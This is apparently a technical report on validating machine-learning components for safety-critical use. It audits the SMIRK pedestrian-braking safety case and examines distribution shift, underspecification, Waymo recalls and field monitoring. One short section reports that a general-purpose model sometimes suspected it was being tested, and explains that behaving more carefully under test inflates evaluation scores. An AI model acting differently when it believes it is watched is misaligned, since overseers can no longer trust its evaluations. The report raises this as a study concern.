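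More data cannot supply information that the input lacks. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree field of view and records frames 1,920 pixels wide. A sign 0.75 metres across is then about 16 pixels wide at 80 metres. If pre-processing shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels, the sign is only about 5 pixels wide. Another 10,000 photographs probably won't help, but a larger input, a longer lens or a second sensor may.

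Hawkins mentions restricting the system to a certain level of fog as one possible outcome of verification, and the same option is open after validation. This restriction works only if the car can detect when the fog is too thick and has a safe way to respond. The team needs to measure how reliably the car detects heavy fog, as it would for any other safety function. Restrictions don't help with signs hidden behind branches, because the car cannot detect that it has missed a sign.

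ISO/PAS 8800, as reproduced by Hawkins, requires developers to identify where the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements, or fulfils them for only part of its input space, and to report this to the team developing the encompassing system. The required outputs include the known insufficiencies and the conditions in which they occur. Reporting therefore accompanies the other decisions. For example, a team that restricts the detector to light fog must still report what happens in heavy fog.

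The car's designers can do much more with a specific result than with "performance is reduced in fog". For example, the report could state that the detector misses 6.3% of signs when visibility is below 100 metres, with limits of 2.5% and 12.7%, and that it usually misses those signs for the whole approach. The designers might then have the car slow to 25 km/h in such fog, a change the detector's developers could not make themselves. With the same gentle braking and reaction time, the car would need about 14 metres to stop instead of 52, so the detector could find the sign much later.

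For the same reason, only the car's safety engineers should accept a restriction or a shortfall. The developers can propose one, but they can seldom judge how often the car will meet heavy fog or what else might go wrong when it slows down.

If the team retrains B, it has to run every slice again, because a detector that has learned to find faint shapes in fog may now mistake trees for signs. The new version also counts as another candidate in the correction for selection.

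### The record and the handover

A reviewer should be able to recalculate every figure without asking the developers. The most useful document for this is a table with one row per approach, giving the sign's identity and location, the date, the level of each condition, the result in each frame and the final outcome. With this table, the reviewer can also try slices that the developers did not think of. Alongside it and the development log, the record needs:

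- the exact versions of the model, the pre-processing, the operating threshold and the dataset;
- the pass criterion with its approval date, and any later changes;
- the misses, approaches and confidence limits for every slice, including undecided ones;
- how the team found each slice, and how many others it searched;
- the number of runs per case, if the output varies;
- the known insufficiencies and who received the report on them;
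- the decision, the person responsible, and the reasons for turning down the alternatives.

When a candidate passes, the developers freeze everything in the first item and give it to the independent testers. They should also hand over the list of weak slices. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be challenging and the people who gather it to have "an adversarial mindset", and the known weaknesses give those people somewhere to start. The testers should still look for new weaknesses, or they will only repeat the developers' search.

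It would also help if the developers wrote down, before the test, the miss rate they expect in each condition. If they expect 0.2% on clear days and the testers measure 1%, the likely causes include leakage, selection bias and a validation dataset that does not resemble real road conditions. Without a written prediction, people can easily explain the difference away.

Testers should pass much less information back to the developers. If the candidate fails, the testers can name the requirement and the condition, for example missed signs in heavy rain, without sharing the images. The developers then know what kind of data to collect but cannot train on the particular signs the component missed. Even this short answer reduces the test dataset's independence, so the testers should record each one they give.

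## A worked example: a pedestrian detector for emergency braking

SMIRK is a research system for pedestrian emergency braking that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the AMLAS method to it and publishes the safety case along with the code, images and test results, so readers can follow one component through all of these steps with published figures. SMIRK's detector is a small YOLO network of that period with about 7.5 million parameters, so its scores don't show what detectors can do in 2026. The records are still useful because a reader can recalculate most of them and reach a different verdict.

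RISE's project page, *SMIRK*, rules out any use in a real vehicle. It also limits the safety case to the problems that machine learning introduces, and assumes that the rest of the car's development complies with ISO 26262.

### From two hazards to six numbers

The simulated car has a radar and one camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the images it was trained on. The car then brakes at full power unless this check or a simple test of physical plausibility rejects the object. The AI component consists of both networks and the software around them.

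The ODD is deliberately small. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with speeds of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

At the level of the car, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The hazard analysis found two ways to violate this. The component might miss a pedestrian, or it might cause "ghost braking", which means braking for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. They assign both hazards to the AI component and set six numerical criteria:

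- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images (0.1%) within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

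The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the other limits largely adapt earlier research on pedestrian detection. Borg and colleagues tried out the figure in a feasibility study and in system tests, but they do not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents. They also require the component to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with allowing it to miss 7%. As with the stop signs, the allowance is harmless only if the misses are scattered over many encounters.

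### Eight figures in three datasets

The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable human figures. The team ran the same 616 scripted scenarios with each figure, which crossed the road or walked along it at various speeds, angles and distances. The team also ran 20 scenarios with each of five geometric shapes, representing objects that should not trigger braking. The camera took ten images a second from a stationary car.

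| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Casual man, business-casual woman, business man | Cylinder |
| Internal test data | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification data | Business woman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Splitting by figure prevents the worst leakage, since no figure in the internal test also appears in the training images. Holding back the child and the construction worker also gives the independent testers new figures to use. But every figure follows the same 616 scripts on the same kind of road, so the internal test measures how well the detector detects new figures making familiar movements.

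The developers used about 80% of the development data for training and the rest for validation, and kept all images from each video sequence in the same part. Both parts contain the same three people.

### Where the operating threshold came from

The team chose the operating threshold of 0.448 using the validation part of the development data, which holds 27,843 images. It judged the component on the internal test data, which it had not used to choose the threshold, so that choice does not inflate the internal test result. Both sets are validation datasets in this report's terms.

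The disadvantage is that the threshold was tuned to familiar objects. Borg and colleagues chose it to produce 0.1% false positives per image and describe this as leaving a safety margin, although 0.1% is the limit itself. Only about 0.23% of the development images show a cylinder. If the validation part has the same proportion, it contains roughly 64 cylinder images, and cylinders were also in the training data. The team therefore had little evidence of how the detector would respond to a new shape.

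### The internal test

The internal test data contains 139,526 images, of which 135,139 show a pedestrian.

| Criterion | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Misses, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% |
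| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% |

The largest position error was 12.7 centimetres, well within the limit. The detector alone produced more than four times as many false positives as the limit allows, so the threshold did not work for new shapes.

The component passed only with the check. The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds images like those in its training data fairly well and others badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. The check rejected every sphere and cone. The 13 false positives that remained within 80 metres were badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians. The team had planned the check from the start rather than adding it after a bad result, so it seems right to judge the component with it. That means using the last column for every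 criterion, including misses.

### Auditing the pass

Borg and colleagues calculate the true-positive rate by dividing the 101,320 correct detections by all 105,588 images within 80 metres, including about 4,100 with no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.1%. The true-positive rate should equal recall, which counts only images with a pedestrian and was 99.8%. This error makes the component's true-positive rate look worse and its miss rate look slightly better (0.28% instead of 0.30%). Adding empty images would lower both rates, and if 8% of the images were empty, a perfect detector would fail the 93% criterion.

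The overall false-positive rate understates the check's effect on shapes. Subtracting the results for the male and female figures from the total leaves 1,000 images of shapes, which account for 688 of the detector's 711 false positives across all distances. Without the check, the detector reported about two pedestrians for every three images of a sphere or cone. The overall rate is low only because shapes make up less than 1% of the dataset. In the car, the detector is used only on objects that the radar finds in the car's path, so the rate for those objects matters far more than the rate per image. The check made no errors on shapes, but this is limited evidence because the 1,000 images come from only 40 scenarios. Even if these were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on the check's failure rate would be 7.2%.

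One slice of 778 images contains 169 of the detector's 191 misses, so its miss rate is about 22%. With the check, the rate is 24%. Borg and colleagues call the slice "occluded", but it consists of pedestrians whose box touches the edge of the image because they are entering or leaving the camera's view. Neighbouring images are similar, but even if the 778 counted as only 78 independent ones, the lower limit on the 22% would be about 14%, twice the permitted 7%.

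Whether this counts as a failure again depends on the wording of the requirements. The 7% limit covers all images within 50 metres, and the component easily meets it. But under a separate robustness requirement, the component must also perform "as required in all situations" within the ODD, and people do walk into view from the side. Borg and colleagues record the weakness as expected and treat the requirement as met.

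The danger depends on how many images in a row the detector misses. With this camera's 45-degree field of view, a person entering the picture 10 metres ahead is about 4 metres to the side. Running at 4 metres a second, they reach the middle of the car's path in one second, and a car at 36 km/h covers the 10 metres in the same time. The car travels a metre between images, so each miss can delay braking by a metre. One missed image would matter little, but several in a row could determine whether the car hits the person. The published slice results are counts of images and do not show how many misses were consecutive.

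The criterion for five-image sequences should help with this, but it has two versions. Borg and colleagues' written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but they use a limit of 3% in their results tables. The component passes both in the internal test, so the discrepancy doesn't change the result at this stage.

Finally, the pedestrian images come from only 1,232 scenarios, so their effective number is far below 139,526. If the component had succeeded in every scenario, and the scenarios were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.24%. That would be a good result, but it would apply only to the two people in the dataset. They are a sample of only two from the range of how pedestrians look, and success with both would be compatible with failure on up to 78% of other people.

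### What a reviewer could conclude at this point

From the internal test alone, a careful reviewer could accept that the component reliably finds two ordinarily dressed adults when they are fully in view, in simulated daylight and with movements like those in training. The reviewer could also accept that the check rejects spheres and cones under the same conditions at 10 metres or more. The team had switched the check off at closer range because it could not tell cylinders from pedestrians there.

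That is enough to justify independent verification, but not to claim that the component meets its requirements. Before the handover, the reviewer should ask the team to decide whether the 7% limit applies to people at the edge of the image, choose between the 1% and 3% limits, and report results by scenario. The team should also tell the car's designers about the weakness at the edge, whether or not it decides that the 7% limit applies there.

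The largest unknown would be how the check treats unfamiliar people. It is meant to reject whatever does not resemble its training images, which showed three people. It added only 21 misses in the internal test, but both new figures wore clothes much like those of the first three.

### The independent verification

Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model ran the verification, using 208,884 images. The detector alone did about as well as before. Its miss rate within 50 metres was 0.18%, and its false positive rate was again too high, at 0.21%. With the check, the false positive rate fell to 0.015%, but the miss rate rose to 3.2%, ten times the rate in the internal test.

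The results for each figure explain the rise. Each figure has about 69,000 images, and the table counts misses at all distances.

| Figure | Test | Misses, detector alone | Misses, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual woman | Internal | 91 | 102 |
| Business-casual man | Internal | 99 | 109 |
| Business woman | Verification | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | Verification | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | Verification | 4,126 | 4,329 |

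The detector found the construction worker more reliably than anyone else, but the check then rejected him more than 2,500 times, presumably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in its training data. All the misses added by the check occurred within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues give no separate rate for him at that range, but if he appears in a third of the close images, the component missed him in roughly 8% of them, which is above the 7% limit. They do not discuss this result and name children as the most troublesome slice, although the component missed the child in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres. Nearly all misses of the child occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the ODD.

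Their comparison is harder to interpret because the two rates have different denominators. The 99.4% true-positive rate they report for children within 80 metres is a percentage of images with a pedestrian, while the 94.4% for the whole dataset is a percentage of all images. Measured the same way as the rate for children, the rate for the whole dataset is 98.0%.

With the check, 2.3% of the five-image sequences contained two or more misses. The component therefore meets the sequence criterion under the 3% limit in the tables but not under the 1% limit in the requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all requirements. A reviewer who had insisted on one limit after the internal test would have avoided arguing over which one to apply once the result was known.

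The 2.3% also shows that the misses cluster, since only 0.37% of sequences would contain two or more misses if the component missed about 2% of images independently. Clustering is especially serious here because SMIRK applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that the check rejects once stays rejected for the rest of the encounter. If the worker's rejections came in separate runs of ten images, for example, they would affect about 250 of his 616 scenarios. The car could then fail to brake for him in up to 40% of encounters, even though the miss rate per image is 8%.

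The obvious way to repair the check is to train it on more kinds of clothing, including the construction worker's. The three datasets already use all eight figures, so an equally independent test of the new version would need new figures.

### The tests in the simulated car

In the last stage, the team tested the component in the moving car. They ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings. The car never braked for a shape. In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it began braking at the first image after the radar's warning. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed.

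Even so, the car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25. In one case the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres a second before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres a second before hitting her. Both count as passes, because the test requires only that the car start to brake.

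No image dataset could have revealed these collisions, since the detector made no mistake in either case. The short distances that Borg and colleagues point to do not seem to fully explain the second collision. The first collision implies braking at about 4 m/s². The same braking from 20 metres should have slowed the car to about 11 m/s in the second, so a reviewer would want to know when the brakes took effect.

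The system tests did not expose the problem with the construction worker. He appears in only four of the 25 scenarios, and the car braked for him each time. Four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, and the altered copies are too similar to lower that limit by much. The 25 scenarios also cannot cover every pair of conditions, although Borg and colleagues say they do, because six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs and each scenario can cover only one. For example, the worker never walks straight towards the car or straight away from it.

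### Later work on SMIRK

Borg and colleagues say the simulator particularly limits the value of their negative examples, because a scene contains only what someone has scripted. A real country road has bushes, signposts and animals that might look like a pedestrian.

*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by other researchers, argues that the SMIRK data does not represent inner-city junctions well enough, because it never shows more than one pedestrian. The criticism does not contradict the original safety case, which covers only country roads with at most one person, but it does rule out reusing the results for a car that drives in towns. Gu and colleagues extended the data to groups of pedestrians, calling the result MoreSMIRK, and used it to classify crossings in real Canadian street videos. They did not set out to retest SMIRK's braking component.

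AI Sweden's public page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* covers both collections. Another team could use the original images and the published code to calculate the most important number missing from the safety case, which is the share of the construction worker's 616 scenarios in which the check rejects him at least once.

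## Why a component that passes can still fail in use

SMIRK's component passed its internal test and then repeatedly rejected a construction worker, presumably because everyone in its training images wore ordinary clothes. A validation score measures how one set of parameters performs on one set of images. It predicts performance in use only if the inputs in use are similar to those images and nobody has since changed the component or the system around it.

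### When the inputs are different

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development and the inputs the component receives in operation. Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes, for example because a car drives at night more often than its makers expected. The team can then reweight its miss rates to match the new mix, but this does not help if the inputs are of a new kind.

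For example, in 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that warns doctors when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured an AUC of 0.63 on their own patients, where random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Outside evaluations of the model have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

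*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) suggests that the model's inputs and labels also hurt its performance, so distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Epic also had not used clinical criteria to decide which patients counted as having sepsis, so the outside researchers were partly measuring a different outcome.

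In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each fine-tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
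| Cases left out because sepsis began in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The AUC roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, so a model does not always score lower in an outside evaluation. The first version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Some of the difference in AUC between hospitals probably comes from differences in their patients. Half of the visits to Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, and many of those patients must have been easy to recognise as low-risk, which raises the AUC without making the model better.

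The difference in thresholds is more worrying. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to alert its doctors at a score of 14, while Emory could wait until 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. The AUC would not have shown this because it summarizes performance across all thresholds.

Even 60% is a generous estimate of the share of cases caught at Michigan. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting them as missed lowers the share to about 42%.

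Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. Before selling cars in a new country, a carmaker can do the same by recording a few hundred approaches there and checking both the operating threshold and the miss rate.

### Models that score alike and behave differently

Two models can have the same validation score and still produce very different outputs for the same new input. This problem, called underspecification, occurs when the training data and the validation score don't determine which of many possible models training will produce.

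D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet. They changed only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million other images. They tested all the models on corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

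| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet-50 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images. Their accuracy on pixelated images varied more than twenty times as much, enough that the best and worst of 50 models would typically be about 11 percentage points apart. Accuracy on ordinary images did not detectably predict which models would be more accurate on corrupted ones. A developer who picked the model with the best validation score would therefore, in effect, have picked at random with respect to accuracy on pixelated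 images.

These were the strongest corruptions in the benchmark, and a detector with an accuracy of 20% would not be used in a car. The spread was much smaller for brightness and on ObjectNet. But the effect also appeared in a medical model intended for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, against 3,712 in the standard test set, but that could not easily explain the difference. For two of the copies, a given score corresponded to almost the same actual risk of disease on the four familiar camera types, but to clearly different risks on the new one. A threshold that suited both copies during validation might therefore suit only one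 of them in a clinic that used the new type of camera.

In 2021, Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of models and found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on many kinds of shifted data, though less so for some artificial corruptions and for tissue slides from new hospitals. This is compatible with the earlier result because a much better network usually does better on both familiar and shifted data, but small differences between networks with nearly equal scores predict little. Safety teams choosing from a shortlist are mostly comparing networks with such close scores.

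A stop-sign team can check for underspecification by retraining its best candidate with five or ten different seeds and comparing the results on foggy, blurred and badly lit images. If the results differ widely, the ordinary validation score is a poor guide to performance in those conditions, and the team needs more such images in both training and validation. Any retrained version of candidate B is a new component to evaluate, even if only the seed has changed.

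### Conditions that the evaluation did not cover

In April 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars "did not recognize" the signs. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo says these cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

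Waymo does not say in the report whether its evaluation data included such signs and cones. They may have been missing, or Waymo may have tested the software on them and found too few failures to worry about. The dates illustrate why a gap like this is more dangerous in a fleet than in a single car. All the cars run similar software, so if one car mishandles a closure, every car that reaches it can make the same mistake, whereas human drivers seldom all miss the same sign.

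Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down near them. Every driverless car had the new version by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars still entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Waymo says that none of these incidents led to a collision or injury. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that the company was still working on a remedy. It is not public whether the update failed in the situations it was designed for or the cars met new ones.

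Waymo also says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even though the cars handled closed lanes badly, just as candidate B had a good overall miss rate but failed in heavy fog.

Some conditions are almost impossible to list in advance. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, and then something briefly hid the officer. A team might well list "officer directing traffic" and "partly hidden person" as separate conditions without testing what happens when an officer is hidden halfway through a manoeuvre.

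Developers can guard against such failures by not relying entirely on recognition. Waymo changed how its cars recognise construction zones and also introduced operational measures to identify planned ones. A map serves the same purpose for the stop-sign car, provided that the map and the camera do not fail together.

### Changes after the evaluation

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software change, not a failure to see the bus. The cars were already stopping or had stopped, but Waymo's software has a feature that prevents its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a waiting car as being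 in the way, and the car drove on.

The feature had been in the cars earlier without causing this problem, so testing it before August would not have revealed the fault. The new prediction method may have been more accurate than the old one, although Waymo gives no figures. When a team changes one component, it therefore has to retest the components that use that component's output, including those it has not changed.

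Compression is a more ordinary change. Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then convert it to 8-bit numbers so it runs fast enough on the car's processor. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If a layer's parameters lie between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding shifts each parameter by up to 0.004. Most of these shifts cancel out, but a faded sign that scored 0.46 before compression may score 0.44 afterwards, below candidate B's operating threshold of 0.45.

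Suppose B missed 7 of 4,000 approaches before compression and misses 9 afterwards. The miss rate has risen by only 0.05 percentage points, but B now fails because the correction for fifty candidates allows at most 7 misses. Compression can also change more results than the totals show. The compressed version might find two signs that B used to miss and miss four that B used to find, so the team should compare the two versions approach by approach. It is simpler to compress every serious candidate before judging it, and to run it on the processor that the car will use.

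A new camera can degrade detection much more. The camera in the earlier example had a 60-degree field of view and showed a stop sign about 16 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the carmaker switches to a 90-degree lens with the same number of pixels, the sign is only 9 pixels wide at that distance and does not reach 16 pixels until the car is 46 metres away. A detector that needs 16 pixels would then fail every approach, because to pass it must detect the sign before the car is within 55 metres. The team can get a rough idea of the effect by shrinking its old validation images, but the new lens also changes distortion, colour and glare, so the team needs new recordings before it can rely on the result.

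### When the output changes the next input

A validation dataset is a fixed recording. In use, the component's output affects what the car does, which affects the next frame.

The recordings for a stop-sign detector usually come from cars with human drivers, who see the sign and slow down. A driver who brakes gently, at 2 m/s², takes about 4.5 seconds to cover the last 20 metres, so a camera running at ten frames a second records 45 frames. If the detector misses the sign and the car stays at 50 km/h, the car covers the same distance in 1.4 seconds and the camera records only 14 frames, with more motion blur. The validation dataset therefore makes recovering from an early miss look easier than it is.

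This distorts SR1, which counts all frames within 80 metres. It has little effect on the criterion for missed approaches, which only counts detections made before the car is within 55 metres. A driver braking gently would hardly have begun to slow down by then. Choosing a criterion that stops counting at the point where the car must act is an easy way to guard against this kind of feedback. To assess the remaining effects of feedback, the team needs a simulator or a test track, where the car's own decisions determine what the camera sees.

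Once a component is in use, its output can also distort the labels used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if they had organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which they inferred from orders for antibiotics and a body fluid culture. During the study, the new Epic model was sending alerts to doctors. A doctor who responded to an alert by ordering both would have supplied part of the evidence that the alert was right. Early treatment might also prevent organ dysfunction, and a useful alert would then count as a false alarm. Sepsis rates stayed close to earlier ones after the switch to the new model, which suggests that the switch had no large effect. But doctors had already been receiving alerts from the old model, so we can't tell from this comparison what the rates would have been without any alerts.

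### Components that may recognise a test

A component may contain a general-purpose model, for example one that describes a scene in words. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and developers have reported the same of more recent models. If a model acts more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how carefully it acts otherwise, which makes its behaviour in use harder to predict. Building test cases from recordings of real operation should help, but a team cannot easily confirm that the model no longer distinguishes tests from real use.

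### What the later checks can catch

| Check | Gap it closes | Gap it leaves | How the validation result helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test data | Leakage and selection bias | Conditions missing from both datasets | It rejects weak candidates and shows testers where to look |
| Trials in the complete system | Faults in timing, hardware, feedback and the car's response | Rare conditions, because each trial is slow | It helps the team choose which conditions to try |
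| Input monitors | Inputs that look unfamiliar | Confident errors on inputs that look familiar | Its images show how often the monitor rejects good inputs |
| Staged release | Faults frequent enough to appear in the early miles | Rarer faults | It gives a miss rate to compare with the early results |
| Field data | Conditions that nobody listed | Failures that nobody notices or reports | Its images show whether a repair has broken something else |

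Testers can use independent test data to find new kinds of failure only if they collect it differently from the developers' data. The 50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues would still have scored about the same on new images drawn at random from the same source as the ImageNet validation images. SMIRK's testers found the problem with the construction worker because they used figures that the developers had not used.

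Trials of the complete system can reveal that a car responds badly to a correct detection. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit reached a flooded section that it could not safely cross. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and slowed down, but drove on. In a test of the detector alone, the detection would have counted as a success. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. That restriction relies on weather information and maps, so it will not help with floods that can't be predicted from either.

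An input monitor's usefulness also depends on what happens after it raises a warning. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the car's request for help did not prevent the violation.

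A team should therefore include the response to warnings in its calculation. In the earlier example, a component missed 1% of signs but gave a warning for four out of five of those, which left 0.2% missed without a warning. If the person or system receiving the warning responds wrongly 5% of the time, another 0.04% of signs lead to a failure. The total of 0.24% no longer meets a limit of 0.2%.

In a staged release, the maker first puts a new version in a few cars and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from common faults, but a stage small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal a rare fault. Waymo knows of 12 police citations for the school-bus behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Its cars then drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If only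 5% of the fleet had received the August release at first, it would have taken about eight months to reach a 95% chance of at least one such citation, compared with less than two weeks for the whole fleet.

Waymo's own monitoring can find incidents that the police never see, as it did with the first known incident, on 22 September. A company can also shorten the wait by sending the first cars past many school buses with a safety driver on board. Neither measure helps much with a fault that nobody has thought to look for.

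Field data reveals unexpected conditions, but it can take a long time to show whether a repair has worked. Waymo validated its school-bus fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. However, Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The regulator has yet to determine their causes. The original fault may have survived, or different faults may have produced the same violation. In the January incident, for example,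 a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but its weight depends on how many stopped school buses the cars have met since then. Schools close for the summer, which reduces encounters, and a citation requires a witness or a camera. Calculating an upper limit on the violation rate requires the number of encounters. For example, if there were 300 recorded encounters and no violation, the upper 95% limit would be 1%.

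The validation result makes field data easier to interpret. Suppose a stop-sign detector passed with a miss-rate limit of 0.5% in heavy fog. After the cars' first winter, the maker compares their records with a map and finds that they missed 6 signs on 300 foggy approaches. If the true miss rate were 0.5%, six or more misses would occur less than 1% of the time. The maker therefore has good reason to suspect that the fog, the cameras or the software differ from those in the evaluation, and can restrict driving in fog while it investigates. Without a validated rate for fog, it would have no clear idea whether six misses were unusual.

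The team should put the images from those six approaches into the part of the validation dataset that developers may inspect. It needs images from new approaches to other signs in fog to judge the repaired detector.
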